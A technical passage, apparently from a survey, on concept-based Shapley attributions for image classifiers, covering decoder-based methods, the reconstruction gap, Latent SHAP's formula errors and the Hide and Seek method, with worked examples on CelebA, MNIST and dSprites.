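Few users would ask how much a frequency band contributed to a decision about a face. A variational autoencoder can give the explainer features closer to everyday concepts. It consists of an encoder and a decoder trained together to rebuild images, though the rebuilt images are only approximate. In a disentangled version, the training also pushes each latent feature to control one property.

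De Mijolla and colleagues used dSprites, a data set of synthetic white shapes, as their benchmark because they knew in advance from the hand-written pixel-counting rule which features should matter. The images vary only in shape, size, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. The attributions matched the rule and separated size from shape, which a heat map can't do because both involve the same pixels.

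The researchers achieved this partly by rotating the latent space so that its position features lined up with the horizontal and vertical axes. Without the rotation, two diagonal movements could have split the attribution for vertical position, and someone explaining a model without knowing which features to look for wouldn't know how to rotate the space. The benchmark is also stronger evidence for the ranking of the features than for the size of their scores. Because dSprites contains an image for every combination of the five properties, a stricter test could compute Shapley values from real images and compare them with those from decoded ones.

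The results were less clean on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The classifier, another hand-written rule, detected whether a digit contains a hole, meaning a patch of black background enclosed by the strokes. The digit's identity received the largest global attribution. This is reasonable, since 0, 6, 8 and 9 almost always have a hole while 1, 3, 5 and 7 almost never do. Writing style and stroke thickness also received attribution. Some people close the top of a 4 and others leave it open, and a thick stroke can fill a small hole.

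But the latent features were entangled. Changing stroke thickness also changed the size of the hole, and the feature for writing style mixed up 7s and 9s. If a change of style turns a 7 into a 9, a hole appears, and the explanation attributes to style an effect of the digit. De Mijolla and colleagues say this can slightly corrupt the explanation. An explainer has to inspect the decoded digits to judge how much, because the attributions would look the same if handwriting really had that much influence.

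### Faces without a latent code

The framework needs a mixed image for each coalition, but the explainer can make it by any method. De Mijolla and colleagues could therefore use the image editor STGAN for CelebA.

An "unlabelled" feature covers everything that isn't on the attribute list, such as the image background or the shape of the nose. In practice, it determines which picture STGAN edits. If the coalition includes "unlabelled", STGAN starts from the photograph and changes the attributes outside the coalition to match the background person's. Otherwise, it starts from the background person's picture and changes the attributes inside the coalition to match the photograph's.

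The attractiveness classifier was a small network that labelled 78.7% of new photographs correctly, compared with about 51% for always guessing the more common label. Gender had the largest global influence, and age, eyeglasses and blond hair also mattered. Women in CelebA are more than twice as likely as men to be labelled "attractive". Gender's high global Shapley value means that gender helps the classifier reproduce these labels, including their bias.

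The local explanations were more mixed. For one man whom the classifier rated as not attractive, being male counted towards that rating and being young counted against it. For another man, whom it rated as attractive, a large part of the attribution went to "unlabelled". From this the user can tell that the list of concepts misses something important, but not what it is.

To check the setup, the researchers trained the same kind of network to detect whether a person's mouth is slightly open, which is one of STGAN's attributes. The network reached 91.8% accuracy, and most of the attribution went to that attribute, as it should. This is an easy case, though, because a mouth takes up a small area that STGAN can change without altering the rest of the face, while age affects the whole face.

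### The reconstruction gap

A decoder that only approximates the inverse changes what the attributions add up to. The full coalition N takes every latent feature from the photograph x, so the background pictures drop out of the average and v(N) = f(dec(enc(x))). This is the score of the photograph's reconstruction. The empty coalition takes every feature from the background, so v(∅) is the average score of the reconstructions of the background pictures x′. By efficiency,

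Σ φ(i) = f(dec(enc(x))) − average over x′ of f(dec(enc(x′)))

The original photograph's score, f(x), doesn't appear in this equation. The difference f(x) − f(dec(enc(x))) is the reconstruction gap.

Suppose the classifier scores the photograph 0.90 and its reconstruction 0.72, and the reconstructed background pictures average 0.30. The attributions then add up to 0.42, the difference between 0.72 and 0.30, and leave the remaining 0.18 of the photograph's score unexplained. That 0.18 comes from detail that the encoder or decoder lost, perhaps fine skin texture or an earring, so no latent feature can receive credit for it. If losing this detail pushes the score below the decision threshold, the attributions explain the classifier's decision about the reconstruction, which differs from its decision about the photograph.

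The reference score also has a gap. If the original background pictures average 0.36, their reconstructions score 0.06 lower on average. The photograph's score is 0.54 above the original background average, which equals the attributions' total of 0.42, plus the photograph's gap of 0.18, minus the background's gap of 0.06. Global Shapley values have the same problem because they measure how well the classifier does on reconstructions. If it is less accurate on reconstructions than on real photographs, the values add up to less than they should.

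Measuring the gap takes almost no extra computation, since the user already has f(x) and the explainer already computes v(N). A large gap clearly indicates a problem, but a small gap is weaker evidence that the decoder works well. The decoder may lose one detail that raises the score and another that lowers it by the same amount. It may also reconstruct the photograph well but do badly on mixtures, which make up almost all of the queries.

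Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, used an autoencoder to explain networks that detect disease in chest X-rays. They warn that a decoder that isn't expressive enough can't correctly represent the features the classifier uses. Their explanations start from the classifier's score for the reconstructed X-ray, not the original. The method needs gradients, but comparing the classifier's scores for the two images takes only queries.

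Measures of image quality are a poor substitute for this comparison. *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) shows that for small latent errors, the expected squared pixel error is approximately the trace of GC, where G describes the decoder's sensitivity in each latent direction and C describes the size of the errors in each direction. Two encoders with equally accurate latent features can therefore produce images of different quality. Similarly, the change in the classifier's score is, to first order, the pixel error multiplied by the classifier's gradient and summed over all pixels. Losing the thin frame of a pair of glasses may therefore change the score far more than blurring a large area of wall.

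### Accounting for lost detail

Giving the autoencoder more latent features can shrink the gap, but it also makes the list of attributions longer and can make each feature harder to interpret. Cohen and colleagues varied the size of their autoencoder's latent code while explaining predictions of an enlarged heart. With a large code, changing the latent features produced scattered spots that didn't clearly alter the disease. With a smaller code, the heart grew and shrank, but if the code was too small, the ribs disappeared. They settled on 4,608 numbers, which is far too many for a list of attributions. They also suspect that learning to reproduce small details late in training makes large ones harder to control.

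The explainer can also keep the lost detail as an extra feature. Singh and colleagues mention in a footnote that an explanation may need the residual, the original input minus its reconstruction, when a transform isn't perfectly invertible. In a Shapley calculation, the explainer can add the residual r = x − dec(enc(x)) to the decoded image only for coalitions that include this feature. The full coalition then reproduces the original photograph, and the attributions add up to f(x) − v(∅), or 0.60 in the example.

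The residual's attribution usually differs from 0.18 because it also depends on how much the residual changes the background pictures' scores. To keep the arithmetic short, we can treat all the latent features as one block. The photograph's latent features score 0.72 without the residual and 0.90 with it, an increase of 0.18. If adding the same residual to the reconstructed background pictures raises their average score only from 0.30 to 0.34, an increase of 0.04, then the residual gets the average of the two increases, which is 0.11, and the latent features get 0.49.

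This fixes the total, but it produces strange images. A face's residual contains details such as eyelashes and hair edges, positioned as they were in that face's photograph. On another face, these details appear as faint outlines, and the classifier may react to them. The "unlabelled" feature for CelebA avoids the problem because STGAN always starts from a complete photograph. It also removes the gap if, for the full coalition, the explainer sends the photograph directly to the classifier instead of passing it through STGAN first.

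Finally, one can train the decoder to preserve what the classifier responds to. *Explaining in Style* (2021) points out that an image generator trained on medical scans may not learn the signs of a particular disease, in which case it can't help explain a classifier for that disease. Its method, StylEx, adds a penalty whenever the classifier's output on the generated image differs from its output on the original. It also gives the generator the classifier output that the generated image should produce.

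This addresses the gap directly, but it is a problem for anyone with only query access, because training a generator on such a penalty normally requires gradients from the classifier. It also makes a small gap weaker evidence, because the generator might learn to reproduce the classifier's output either by restoring the relevant detail or by adding some other pattern that has the same effect on the score.

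### Attributes that affect one another

With a well-disentangled decoder, the explainer changes one attribute and leaves the others alone, as if people could age without their hair turning grey. A causal generative model can let one attribute affect another. It combines an image generator G with a diagram of which attributes cause which. To find out what a picture would have looked like with different attributes, it first uses an encoder E to recover everything that the attributes don't cover, such as a person's handwriting. It then changes an attribute, updates any others that depend on it, and generates

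x′ = G(E(x, a), a′)

where a is the original list of attributes and a′ the new one.

Taylor-Melanson, Sadeghi and Matwin (2024), in *Causal Generative Explainers Using Counterfactual Inference*, combined such models with SHAP on Morpho-MNIST, a version of MNIST in which every digit has a known thickness, intensity and slant. In its causal diagram, thicker strokes are also brighter. Since their digit classifier takes images and not attributes, they defined a new function on the attributes,

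f̂(a) = average over z of f(G(z, a))

where z stands for randomly drawn handwriting styles, and ran SHAP on f̂. Slant and thickness turned out to affect the classification most, and intensity mattered less. The two image generators they tried gave similar rankings but different values.

These attributions explain a set of attribute values rather than a particular image. They add up to f̂(a) minus a reference score, and f̂(a) is an average over many digits that share the same attributes. So even a perfect generator would leave a gap between f̂(a) and the classifier's score for the user's own digit. The researchers chose this deliberately, because many images can have the same attributes, but they averaged over only four styles. If scores for different styles have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of four has a standard error of 0.1.

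The causal diagram also influences the attributions less than one might expect. SHAP treats thickness and intensity as separate inputs to f̂, so replacing the thickness leaves the intensity unchanged. If thick strokes are easier to recognise only because they are brighter, SHAP attributes the whole effect to intensity. Elsewhere in the paper, Taylor-Melanson and colleagues vary thickness through the causal model, which also changes intensity, and they warn that an apparent effect of thickness is probably due to intensity. To get causal attributions, they would have to update the dependent attributes in every coalition, as *Causal Shapley Values* does for ordinary features.

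*Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues, 2022) replaced Shapley values with two probabilities. An attribute's necessity is the probability that a face rated attractive would lose this rating if the attribute changed. Its sufficiency is the probability that a face rated not attractive would become attractive to the classifier after the change. If 90 faces without a moustache are rated attractive and 72 of them lose the rating when a moustache is added, the necessity score for adding a moustache is 0.80. Like removal scores, these probabilities describe the effects of specific changes and don't add up to the prediction.

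To change an attribute, the researchers trained a small network that moves a face's latent code in StyleGAN2, a generator of realistic faces, until a separate classifier detects the requested attribute. A second term in the training loss keeps the new code close to the original. Adding make-up and making the face younger were the changes most sufficient to make a face count as attractive. For a face to remain attractive, it was most necessary that it not become bald or gain a moustache.

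StyleGAN2 had generated all 200 faces in the study, so each one already had an exact latent code and there was no reconstruction gap. However, the results describe only generated faces. A user with a real photograph would first have to find a latent code for it, which would reintroduce the gap.

Alipour and colleagues tested their scores on a logistic regression with known coefficients. Adding an attribute with a negative coefficient, such as baldness, scored high on necessity, and adding youth or make-up, which had positive coefficients, scored highest on sufficiency. However, the regression took its inputs from the attribute classifier, and the network that edits the faces had been trained to match attribute labels from a classifier, so the test gives little evidence about whether the scores would hold for a model that takes pixels as input.

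Despite its causal vocabulary, the method assumes that the six attributes it explains are independent. In the generated images, other attributes often changed along with the intended one. Alipour and colleagues present this as a sign of realism, but also call the failure to separate the attributes' effects a drawback. Deciding between the two descriptions requires a causal diagram. For example, if making a face more feminine also adds make-up, the score for gender includes the effect of the make-up, and without a diagram we can't tell whether it should.

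### Stronger decoders

Newer decoders can edit more attributes. Diffusion models, which generate a picture by gradually removing noise, can follow written instructions, so an explainer no longer needs a training set labelled for every attribute. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) uses a vision-language model to propose attributes at several levels of detail, such as "beard" and particular types of beard. A text-to-image model then edits each attribute into a set of photographs. The attribute's score is the average change in the classifier's logit, its raw output before conversion to a probability. This takes less computation than Shapley values, but it doesn't divide up effects that depend on several attributes at once.

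Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, decode from the latent space of a foundation model, a large network trained for general use. For faces they use CLIP, which was trained to match images with text. They split a photograph's latent code z into components, either by aligning the codes with labelled attributes or by finding the directions in which the codes vary most. To reverse component k, they replace z with z − 2c_k v_k, where c_k is the size of the component and v_k its direction. Their diffusion decoder also receives a second code that preserves the original's background and texture, which serves a similar purpose to the residual. They use the edited images to find and correct faults that classifiers have learned. They don't compute Shapley values, but their components could serve as features in de Mijolla and colleagues' framework.

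Speed is the main advantage. On CelebA, the method produced about 12 edited faces per second on one high-end graphics processor, compared with about 0.02 for SCE, an older method that relies on gradients. Scoring all coalitions of ten features with 100 background pictures takes about 102,000 images. At those rates, the new decoder would take less than two and a half hours to generate them, and SCE would take about two months.

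The edits are fast but can be unreliable. Bender and Morik counted an edit as successful only if it changed the classifier's prediction as intended and did the same for a second network, trained from scratch to imitate the first. The second condition excludes edits that exploit quirks of one network. For an ordinary network that detects blond hair, 42% of their edits succeeded, compared with 92% for SCE. They suspect that their method of recovering the second code loses detail, and that some edits produce latent codes the decoder can't handle. An explainer still has to measure the reconstruction gap.

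More realistic images also make entanglement harder to see. When an old autoencoder fails to separate two attributes, it may produce an odd-looking face, but a modern generator used to make someone look older may add grey hair and glasses and still produce a convincing photograph, because many older people in its training data look like that. Inspecting the images by eye worked for 7s that turned into 9s, but it is no longer enough. It is better to run attribute detectors on the images before and after each edit and record everything that changed, although the detectors also make mistakes.

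## Latent SHAP: attribution without a decoder

A decoder has to turn a list of concepts back into an image, but there is often no single correct image. "Young, smiling, brown hair" fits thousands of photographs, and an attractiveness classifier might score one of them 0.55 and another 0.85. An image generator fills in the missing details, so the score depends partly on which details it adds. For other kinds of data, there may be no generator at all. A security analyst can summarise a day of network traffic as a number of failed logins, but nobody can rebuild the traffic from that number.

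The simplest readable features are easy to turn back into a model input. LIME, for example, divides a photograph into patches and records which are present. As Lundberg and Lee describe, it converts this record back into an image by filling each missing patch with the average of the neighbouring pixels. There is no similar rule for converting a feature such as "smiling" back into an image.

Latent SHAP, a method by Bitton and colleagues, needs only an encoder. When it has no image for a combination of concepts, it scores that combination by averaging the classifier's scores for images with similar concepts.

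### The eight phases

Bitton and colleagues divide the algorithm into eight phases. For a photograph of a face, they work as follows:

1. The explainer draws a background set of other photographs.
2. The encoder converts each background photograph into concept scores.
3. The explainer makes two kinds of mixture. A pixel mixture takes some pixels from the user's photograph and the rest from a background photograph. A concept mixture does the same with concept scores, so it is only a list, such as the user's smile and age combined with a stranger's hair and glasses.
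4. The classifier scores every pixel mixture, and the encoder reads its concepts. This produces a library of images with known concepts and known classifier scores.
5. The explainer measures how close each concept mixture is to every image in the library.
6. It estimates the score of each concept mixture as a weighted average of the library's scores, in which closer images get more weight.
7. For each coalition of concepts, it averages these estimates over the background set.
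8. It fits a weighted regression to the coalition scores, as Kernel SHAP does, and the fitted numbers are the attributions.

In symbols, the estimated score of a concept mixture z is

m̂(z) = Σ w(z, u) f(u), summing over the images u in the library

w(z, u) = exp(p(z, u)) / Σ exp(p(z, u′)), summing over all library images u′

p(z, u) = exp(−D(z, enc(u))² / σ²)

Here D is a distance between two lists of concept scores, and p is the proximity, which is 1 for an exact match and approaches 0 for very different lists. The width σ determines how quickly proximity falls with distance. The second line is a softmax, a standard way of turning a set of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The value of a coalition S is then

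v(S) = average over background images x′ of m̂(z_S(x), z_rest(x′))

This is the value function of the decoder-based framework, except that m̂ replaces the step of decoding the mixture and querying the classifier.

The explainer makes all its queries in phase 4. With 150 background photographs and 100 ways of choosing pixels, it makes 15,000 queries, whether it scores 10 concepts or 39. With a decoder, every additional coalition of concepts requires new queries.

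The pixel mixtures are useful because an image that keeps most of the user's pixels will probably share most of the 39 CelebA attributes with the user, while few if any of 150 strangers will. But each mixture is a patchwork of two faces. Latent SHAP therefore still queries the classifier with artificial images, even though it avoids decoded ones, and Li and Ting's objection to synthetic inputs applies to it as well.

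Patchworks can also create false associations. If a stranger's pixels cover half of the mouth, the encoder may detect less of a smile, and the classifier may lower its score because the face looks damaged. The library would then link smiling with attractiveness even if real photographs showed no such link. How often this happens depends on which pixels the explainer mixes. The algorithm uses every subset of the input features, which is possible for eight numbers but not for thousands of pixels, and Bitton and colleagues don't explain how they chose the subsets for faces.

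### Errors in the printed formulas

The softmax barely favours close matches. Proximity p lies between 0 and 1, so exp(p) lies between 1 and e (about 2.72), and the closest image in the library can outweigh the farthest by at most that factor. If a library contains one exact match and 99 very distant images, the match gets 2.72/(2.72 + 99), or about 2.7% of the weight, compared with 1% if all the images counted equally. If the match has a score of 0.90 and the others average 0.40, the estimate is 0.41.

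A larger library makes this worse. A single exact match among 15,000 images gets less than 0.02% of the weight. Every estimate moves towards the library's overall average, which shrinks the differences between coalitions and therefore the attributions.

This probably happens because the formula applies the exponential twice. Dividing each proximity by the sum of the proximities would give the exact match nearly all of the weight in the first example. A softmax applied to −D²/σ² gives the same weights, so the printed version may come from applying the softmax to the proximities instead of the scaled distances.

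The weight in the final regression is also wrong. For a coalition of size |S| out of n concepts, Bitton and colleagues print

|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

The printed weight is the coefficient from the Shapley formula, but a regression on the coalition scores needs Kernel SHAP's weight. The printed weight equals Kernel SHAP's multiplied by |S|/(n − 1), so it gives larger coalitions relatively more weight than Kernel SHAP does. With ten concepts, a coalition of nine gets nine times the weight of a coalition of one, while Kernel SHAP weights them equally.

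The printed formula also gives the empty coalition a weight of 1/n instead of an infinite one, and it is undefined for the full coalition, where it contains the factorial of −1. It does not force the attributions to add up to v(N) − v(∅).

The attributions are wrong even if the explainer imposes both ends as constraints. In the earlier example with a smile, age and glasses, the Shapley values were 0.35, 0.25 and 0, but the printed weights give 0.37, 0.27 and −0.03. The glasses receive a negative score although they never change the classifier's output.

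These may be mistakes in the write-up rather than in the experiments. Standard SHAP software already contains the correct regression weight, so using it for the last phase would have avoided the second error. The preprint doesn't link to any code that would show whether the experiments contain these mistakes, and Bitton and colleagues posted only one version of it, in November 2022. The package shap_enhanced includes a "Latent SHAP" explainer for time series that cites the preprint, but it uses a different method, which query access doesn't allow. It trains an autoencoder, normally uses the classifier's gradients, and converts the latent scores back into scores for the original inputs.

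Implementations of Latent SHAP should use normalised proximities and Kernel SHAP's weight. The result still depends on σ, but Bitton and colleagues report no value for it. If σ is too large, all the images count about equally, and if it is too small, each estimate rests on one or two images.

### Averages over similar images

Bitton and colleagues explicitly assume a statistical relationship between the inputs and the concepts, and they model each concept mixture as a linear combination of examples whose scores they already have. But the weights depend only on proximity, so the weighted average of those examples' concept scores is not guaranteed to reproduce the mixture.

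With a large library and a suitable width, m̂(z) approaches the average output among library images whose concept scores are z. Latent SHAP divides this average among the concepts, so its attributions don't measure how the classifier responds to a change in one concept. Sarpong and Commey point out that Kernel SHAP's correctness depends on the value function that supplies the regression's targets. Errors in m̂ therefore carry over to the attributions even when the regression is perfect.

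A concept can therefore receive credit because it occurs with the real cause. Suppose a classifier gives 0.80 to every smiling face and 0.40 to every other face, regardless of cheekbones. The library contains 100 real photographs, which are also the background set. Of these, 45 show a smile and high cheekbones, 45 show neither, five show only a smile and five show only high cheekbones. The user's photograph shows both. A library image has a proximity of 0.1 to a mixture if one of the two concepts differs and 0.01 if both differ.

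| How the explainer weights the library | Smile | High cheekbones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches only | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| In proportion to proximity | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Softmax of proximity, as printed | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The error in the second row comes from rare combinations. Only five photographs match the mixture "smiling, without high cheekbones". Another 90 differ from it in one concept, and half of those don't show a smile. The photographs without a smile pull the estimate down from 0.80 to 0.67, which makes it look as if losing the cheekbones lowered the score. The printed softmax worsens the error by giving even more weight to photographs that don't match, and it cuts the total by more than half.

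More photographs would give the explainer closer matches. But 39 yes-or-no attributes can be combined in far more ways than CelebA has photographs, so most mixtures will match no photograph exactly. Ordinary independent replacement makes the model extrapolate to rare mixtures, as *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates. Latent SHAP instead estimates the score of such a mixture from the scores of the nearest images, without running the classifier on the mixture itself.

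Encoder errors cause a bias that more photographs can't remove. Suppose the encoder in the example mislabels one in five smiling faces as "not smiling" and one in five non-smiling faces as "smiling", but always labels cheekbones correctly. Among faces it labels "not smiling" with high cheekbones, 69% are actually smiling, so their average score is 0.68. Among those it labels "not smiling" without high cheekbones, only 3% are smiling, and the average is 0.41. High cheekbones therefore predict the classifier's output even after the explainer accounts for the encoder's smile label, so they receive credit.

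The same happens if the cause is missing from the list of attributes. A classifier might respond to smooth skin, which is not one of CelebA's attributes. If people with heavy make-up usually have smoother skin in photographs, "heavy makeup" will receive credit. A decoder that added make-up without smoothing the skin would show that the make-up had no effect. Averaging over similar images can't show this, because it never changes the make-up while keeping the skin the same.

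This makes Latent SHAP harder to place in the dispute over replacement values. It mixes concepts from different people, as independent replacement does. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) recommends independent replacement for debugging because it can normally show which of two correlated features a model uses. Latent SHAP loses this advantage because it applies the mixing to m̂, which already contains the correlations. In Chen and colleagues' terms, its attributions are at least partly true to the data, even if a user wants them to be true to the model.

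The attributions also don't add up to the difference between the score of the user's photograph, f(x), and the reference score. Although the full coalition takes all its concepts from the photograph, v(N) is an average over library images that resemble it. The user can measure the difference between f(x) and v(N) without further queries. This difference plays the same role as a decoder's reconstruction gap, and it includes the effect of everything about the photograph that the concepts leave out.

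### A test with a known reference

To measure Latent SHAP's accuracy, Bitton and colleagues compared it with ordinary Kernel SHAP, which required a case where an inverse existed. They generated 1,000 examples with eight correlated features. An example belonged to class 1 if the sum of its first four features exceeded the sum of its last four. A logistic regression trained on half the examples classified 98.2% of the other half correctly.

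Their encoder was principal component analysis (PCA), which rotates the data into uncorrelated coordinates. They kept all eight components, so the rotation had an exact inverse. For the reference explanations, they ran Kernel SHAP on the components and used the inverse to query the classifier, but they ran Latent SHAP without the inverse.

They compared each pair of explanations by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of scores are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. With 200 background examples and no noise, the mean over the 500 test examples was 0.93. They then added random noise to the encoder's output. The mean stayed between 0.78 and 0.90 as long as the noise's standard deviation was below 15% of each component's own and the background set had more than 100 examples. Larger background sets made the method more resistant to noise.

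The Latent SHAP paper also tests a naive alternative, which performed very poorly. It runs Kernel SHAP on the original features and then applies the PCA rotation to the attributions, as if they were data. To see why this fails, suppose a model returns x₁ − x₂, both features average 0, and the input is (1, 1). The features' attributions are 1 and −1. PCA replaces the features with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. The model ignores the sum, and the difference is 0 for this input, so both components should score 0. Rotating the attributions instead gives the difference a score of 1.41. Beating this alternative is therefore only weak evidence for Latent SHAP.

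The 0.93 is better evidence, but cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the scores. If Latent SHAP shrank every attribution to a tenth of its correct value, the similarity would still be 1, so the result can't show whether the experiment used the softmax as printed. A similarity of 0.93 also leaves room for sizable errors. Even after the best rescaling, the error is 37% as large as the reference, measuring both by Euclidean length. In the cheekbone example, weighting in proportion to proximity has a cosine similarity of 0.91 to the correct answer, although almost a third of the credit goes to a concept that the classifier ignores.

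The test also used mild noise. When the standard deviation of an encoder's errors is 15% of a component's, its readings still correlate at about 0.99 with the true values, but the similarity could fall to about 0.78. Encoders for faces are much less accurate.

Most importantly, the test leaves out correlated and incomplete concepts, where Latent SHAP is most likely to mislead. The original features were correlated, but PCA removed the correlation. The eight components also contained everything the classifier could use, so no causes were missing. The experiment shows that averaging over neighbours can approximate Kernel SHAP when the concepts are complete and uncorrelated, but CelebA's attributes are incomplete and correlated.

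A smaller problem is that the description of how the data were generated must omit a step, which makes them hard to reproduce. Bitton and colleagues write that they drew every entry of the covariance matrix at random between 1 and 12, but most matrices drawn this way aren't valid covariance matrices. For example, two features with variances of 2 and 3 can't have a covariance of 10.

### Attractive faces

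In the CelebA study, Bitton and colleagues' attractiveness classifier reached an F1 score of 78.5%, and their encoder for the other 39 attributes reached 82.7%. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases that are correctly identified.

The Latent SHAP paper compared its method with a version of SHAP that colours groups of pixels, using two faces that the classifier rated as attractive and two that it rated as unattractive. Latent SHAP named the concepts behind each rating, which the coloured pixels, like other heat maps, did not. It usually gave large positive scores to a few attributes when a face was rated attractive, and it gave small negative scores to many attributes when a face was rated unattractive. The researchers judged the explanations themselves and didn't test whether users understood the classifier better, so the comparison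 shows only that a list of named attributes is easier to read, which was already the reason for using one.

They then checked whether the scores made sense across many photographs. For the ten attributes with the largest average scores, ignoring sign, they compared the scores with each attribute's correlation with the "attractive" label. The two agreed well. Heavy make-up, which correlates positively with the label, contributed positively when present and negatively when absent. Being male correlates negatively, and its scores matched that direction.

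This agreement can't show that the classifier responds to make-up. A method that reported the correlations in the labels without ever querying the classifier would pass the same check perfectly. The attributes are also correlated with one another. According to *Beyond Identity* (2020), a face that CelebA labels as attractive typically belongs to a young woman who wears make-up and probably accessories, while the large majority of the male faces have no lipstick, earrings or make-up. If the classifier responded only to whether a face looked female, heavy make-up would still correlate with its output and, for the reasons above, Latent SHAP could attribute the output to make-up.

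A better check would be to analyse women and men separately. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) groups the 39 attributes into clusters of attributes that tend to occur together, and estimates each cluster's association with the attractiveness label separately for faces labelled male and female. An explainer could similarly build its background set and library only from photographs of women. If the score for heavy make-up then fell sharply, part of the original score probably came from gender. If it stayed the same, other attributes that tend to occur with heavy make-up, such as youth, would remain possible causes.

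### The score for high cheekbones

The size of the background set also affected the results. For one face, "high cheekbones" scored −0.04 with 50 background photographs, which made it the seventh most important attribute. With 150 photographs, its score moved closer to 0 and it dropped out of the top nine. Bitton and colleagues conclude that users should choose the size carefully, but don't give a rule for doing so.

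The second score may be less biased, because a larger set gives closer matches. But the two sets may also have contained different people, and another 50 photographs might have produced a different score. Repeating the calculation with several random sets of 50 would help distinguish these explanations, but the preprint doesn't report doing this. If the scores varied by about 0.04 between sets of 50, the attribute's seventh place would have been due to chance in the sampling.

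High cheekbones are also an especially unreliable concept. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label 1,000 CelebA faces. The two labelers disagreed about high cheekbones in 512 cases, which is no better than chance. They disagreed about smiling in 141 cases and about eyeglasses in three.

CelebA's own labels are more consistent than that. Wu and colleagues found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in the data set, and the labels for high cheekbones contradicted each other in only 343 (7%). The original labellers may therefore have followed a fairly regular cue, possibly a smile, although other people don't share their idea of high cheekbones. *Exploring Correlations in Multiple Facial Attributes through Graph Attention Network* (2018) reports that the two attributes are closely related and suggests that people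 are more likely to see high cheekbones on someone who is smiling.

Networks trained on these labels learn the same association. In a comparison of CelebA classifiers, *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) reports that when an edit changed the output for "smiling", the output for "high cheekbones" changed by 0.90 times as much. Latent SHAP's encoder learned from the same labels, so its "high cheekbones" score probably depends a good deal on whether the person is smiling. A larger background set would reduce the random error in the attribution, but it wouldn't make this latent feature a measure of bone structure.

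### The journal version

The method later appeared in the journal *Machine Learning*. In *Toward Practical Human-Interpretable Explanations*, Malach, Meiseles and colleagues (2025) measure its faithfulness on two controlled data sets, one they generated and dSprites, which contains synthetic white shapes. They also apply it to computer vision, language and cybersecurity, with models that include large language models and ensembles, which combine several models' predictions. These applications need Latent SHAP because they have no invertible map from inputs to concepts.

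These cases also have no reference to compare against. Malach and colleagues present them as demonstrations of practical use, and the quantitative evidence of faithfulness comes from the controlled data sets. dSprites is a more demanding test than eight random numbers because the classifier takes an image as input. But the full data set contains every combination of its properties, so the concepts are again uncorrelated.

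A small change to dSprites would test whether Latent SHAP credits one feature with the effect of another that is correlated with it. The researchers could keep mostly pictures in which large shapes are near the top and small ones near the bottom, and write a classifier that responds only to size. They could still query the classifier with the pictures they left out, so the correct attribution for vertical position under independent replacement would be 0. Any nonzero score for position would be due to its correlation with size, and repeating the test with stronger and weaker correlations would show how much correlation the method can tolerate.

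## Hiding or rewriting one concept at a time

Latent SHAP works without a decoder, but it needs an encoder trained on labelled attributes and a library of scored images. A more direct way to find out whether a smile affects a classifier is to hide the mouth and query the classifier again. The result is a removal score,

r(c) = f(x) − f(x̃)

where x̃ is the photograph x with concept c hidden. The difficult part comes before the subtraction. The explainer has to find the concept in the photograph and hide it without changing anything else that the classifier responds to.

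### Hide and Seek

For both tasks, Tokas and colleagues use SigLIP, a vision-language model. SigLIP converts pictures and phrases into vectors in a shared space, where a picture and a phrase that describes it point in similar directions. The user supplies only a list of concept names and a collection of unlabelled photographs. For each concept, Hide and Seek works as follows:

1. SigLIP converts a phrase such as "photo of a person smiling" into a vector. The explainer subtracts the average vector of a large set of words, because SigLIP places text and images in different parts of the space. It then adjusts the vectors of all the listed concepts until they are at right angles to one another, so that "bald" overlaps less with "male".
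2. The explainer selects the 50 photographs whose vectors are most similar to the concept's.
3. It divides each photograph into patches and compares every patch with the concept vector. It hides the patches whose similarity is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 7% of them.
4. It tries seven ways of filling the hidden patches, including blur, solid black, random noise and a change of hue. For each one, it subtracts the vector of the masked photograph from the vector of the original. It keeps the fill for which this difference points most nearly in the concept's direction.
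5. It queries the classifier with the original and the masked photograph and subtracts the second score from the first.

Because of the adjustment in step 1, adding a concept to the list changes the other concepts' vectors and can therefore change which patches the method hides for them.

For a global score, the explainer averages the differences over the 50 photographs and divides by their standard deviation. This lowers the scores of concepts whose effects vary widely between photographs, so a small, consistent effect can rank above a larger, more variable one. If hiding a hat lowers the probability by 0.30 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15, the hat scores 2. If hiding earrings lowers it by 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the earrings score 5. Tokas and colleagues advise users to compare rankings instead of individual values, but this ranking puts the earrings first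 even though the hat's average effect is three times as large.

With 26 concepts, 50 photographs per concept and two versions of each photograph, the method needs 2,600 queries, far fewer than exact Shapley values would need for even ten latent features.

### Agreement with hand-drawn masks

Tokas and colleagues tested the global scores on three networks. They trained each one on CelebA to predict "attractive" and "male", and on COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes, to recognise 20 classes. To get reference scores for 26 CelebA concepts, they blacked out facial features using existing outlines and averaged the drop in probability over 100 photographs. COCO-Stuff has no outlines for the 103 concepts they tested, so they generated them with a segmentation model.

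The table shows the rank correlation between each method's scores and the reference. A value of 1 means they put the concepts in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The third row gives the best result from three versions of a surrogate, the post-hoc concept bottleneck model.

| Method | CelebA, ResNet-18 | CelebA, ViT | CelebA, ConvNeXt | COCO-Stuff, ResNet-18 | COCO-Stuff, ViT | COCO-Stuff, ConvNeXt |
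|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.615 | 0.507 | 0.421 | 0.315 | 0.342 | 0.257 |
| TCAV | 0.319 | 0.213 | 0.192 | 0.030 | 0.085 | 0.117 |
| Concept bottleneck (best of three) | 0.208 | 0.197 | 0.291 | 0.168 | 0.211 | 0.214 |

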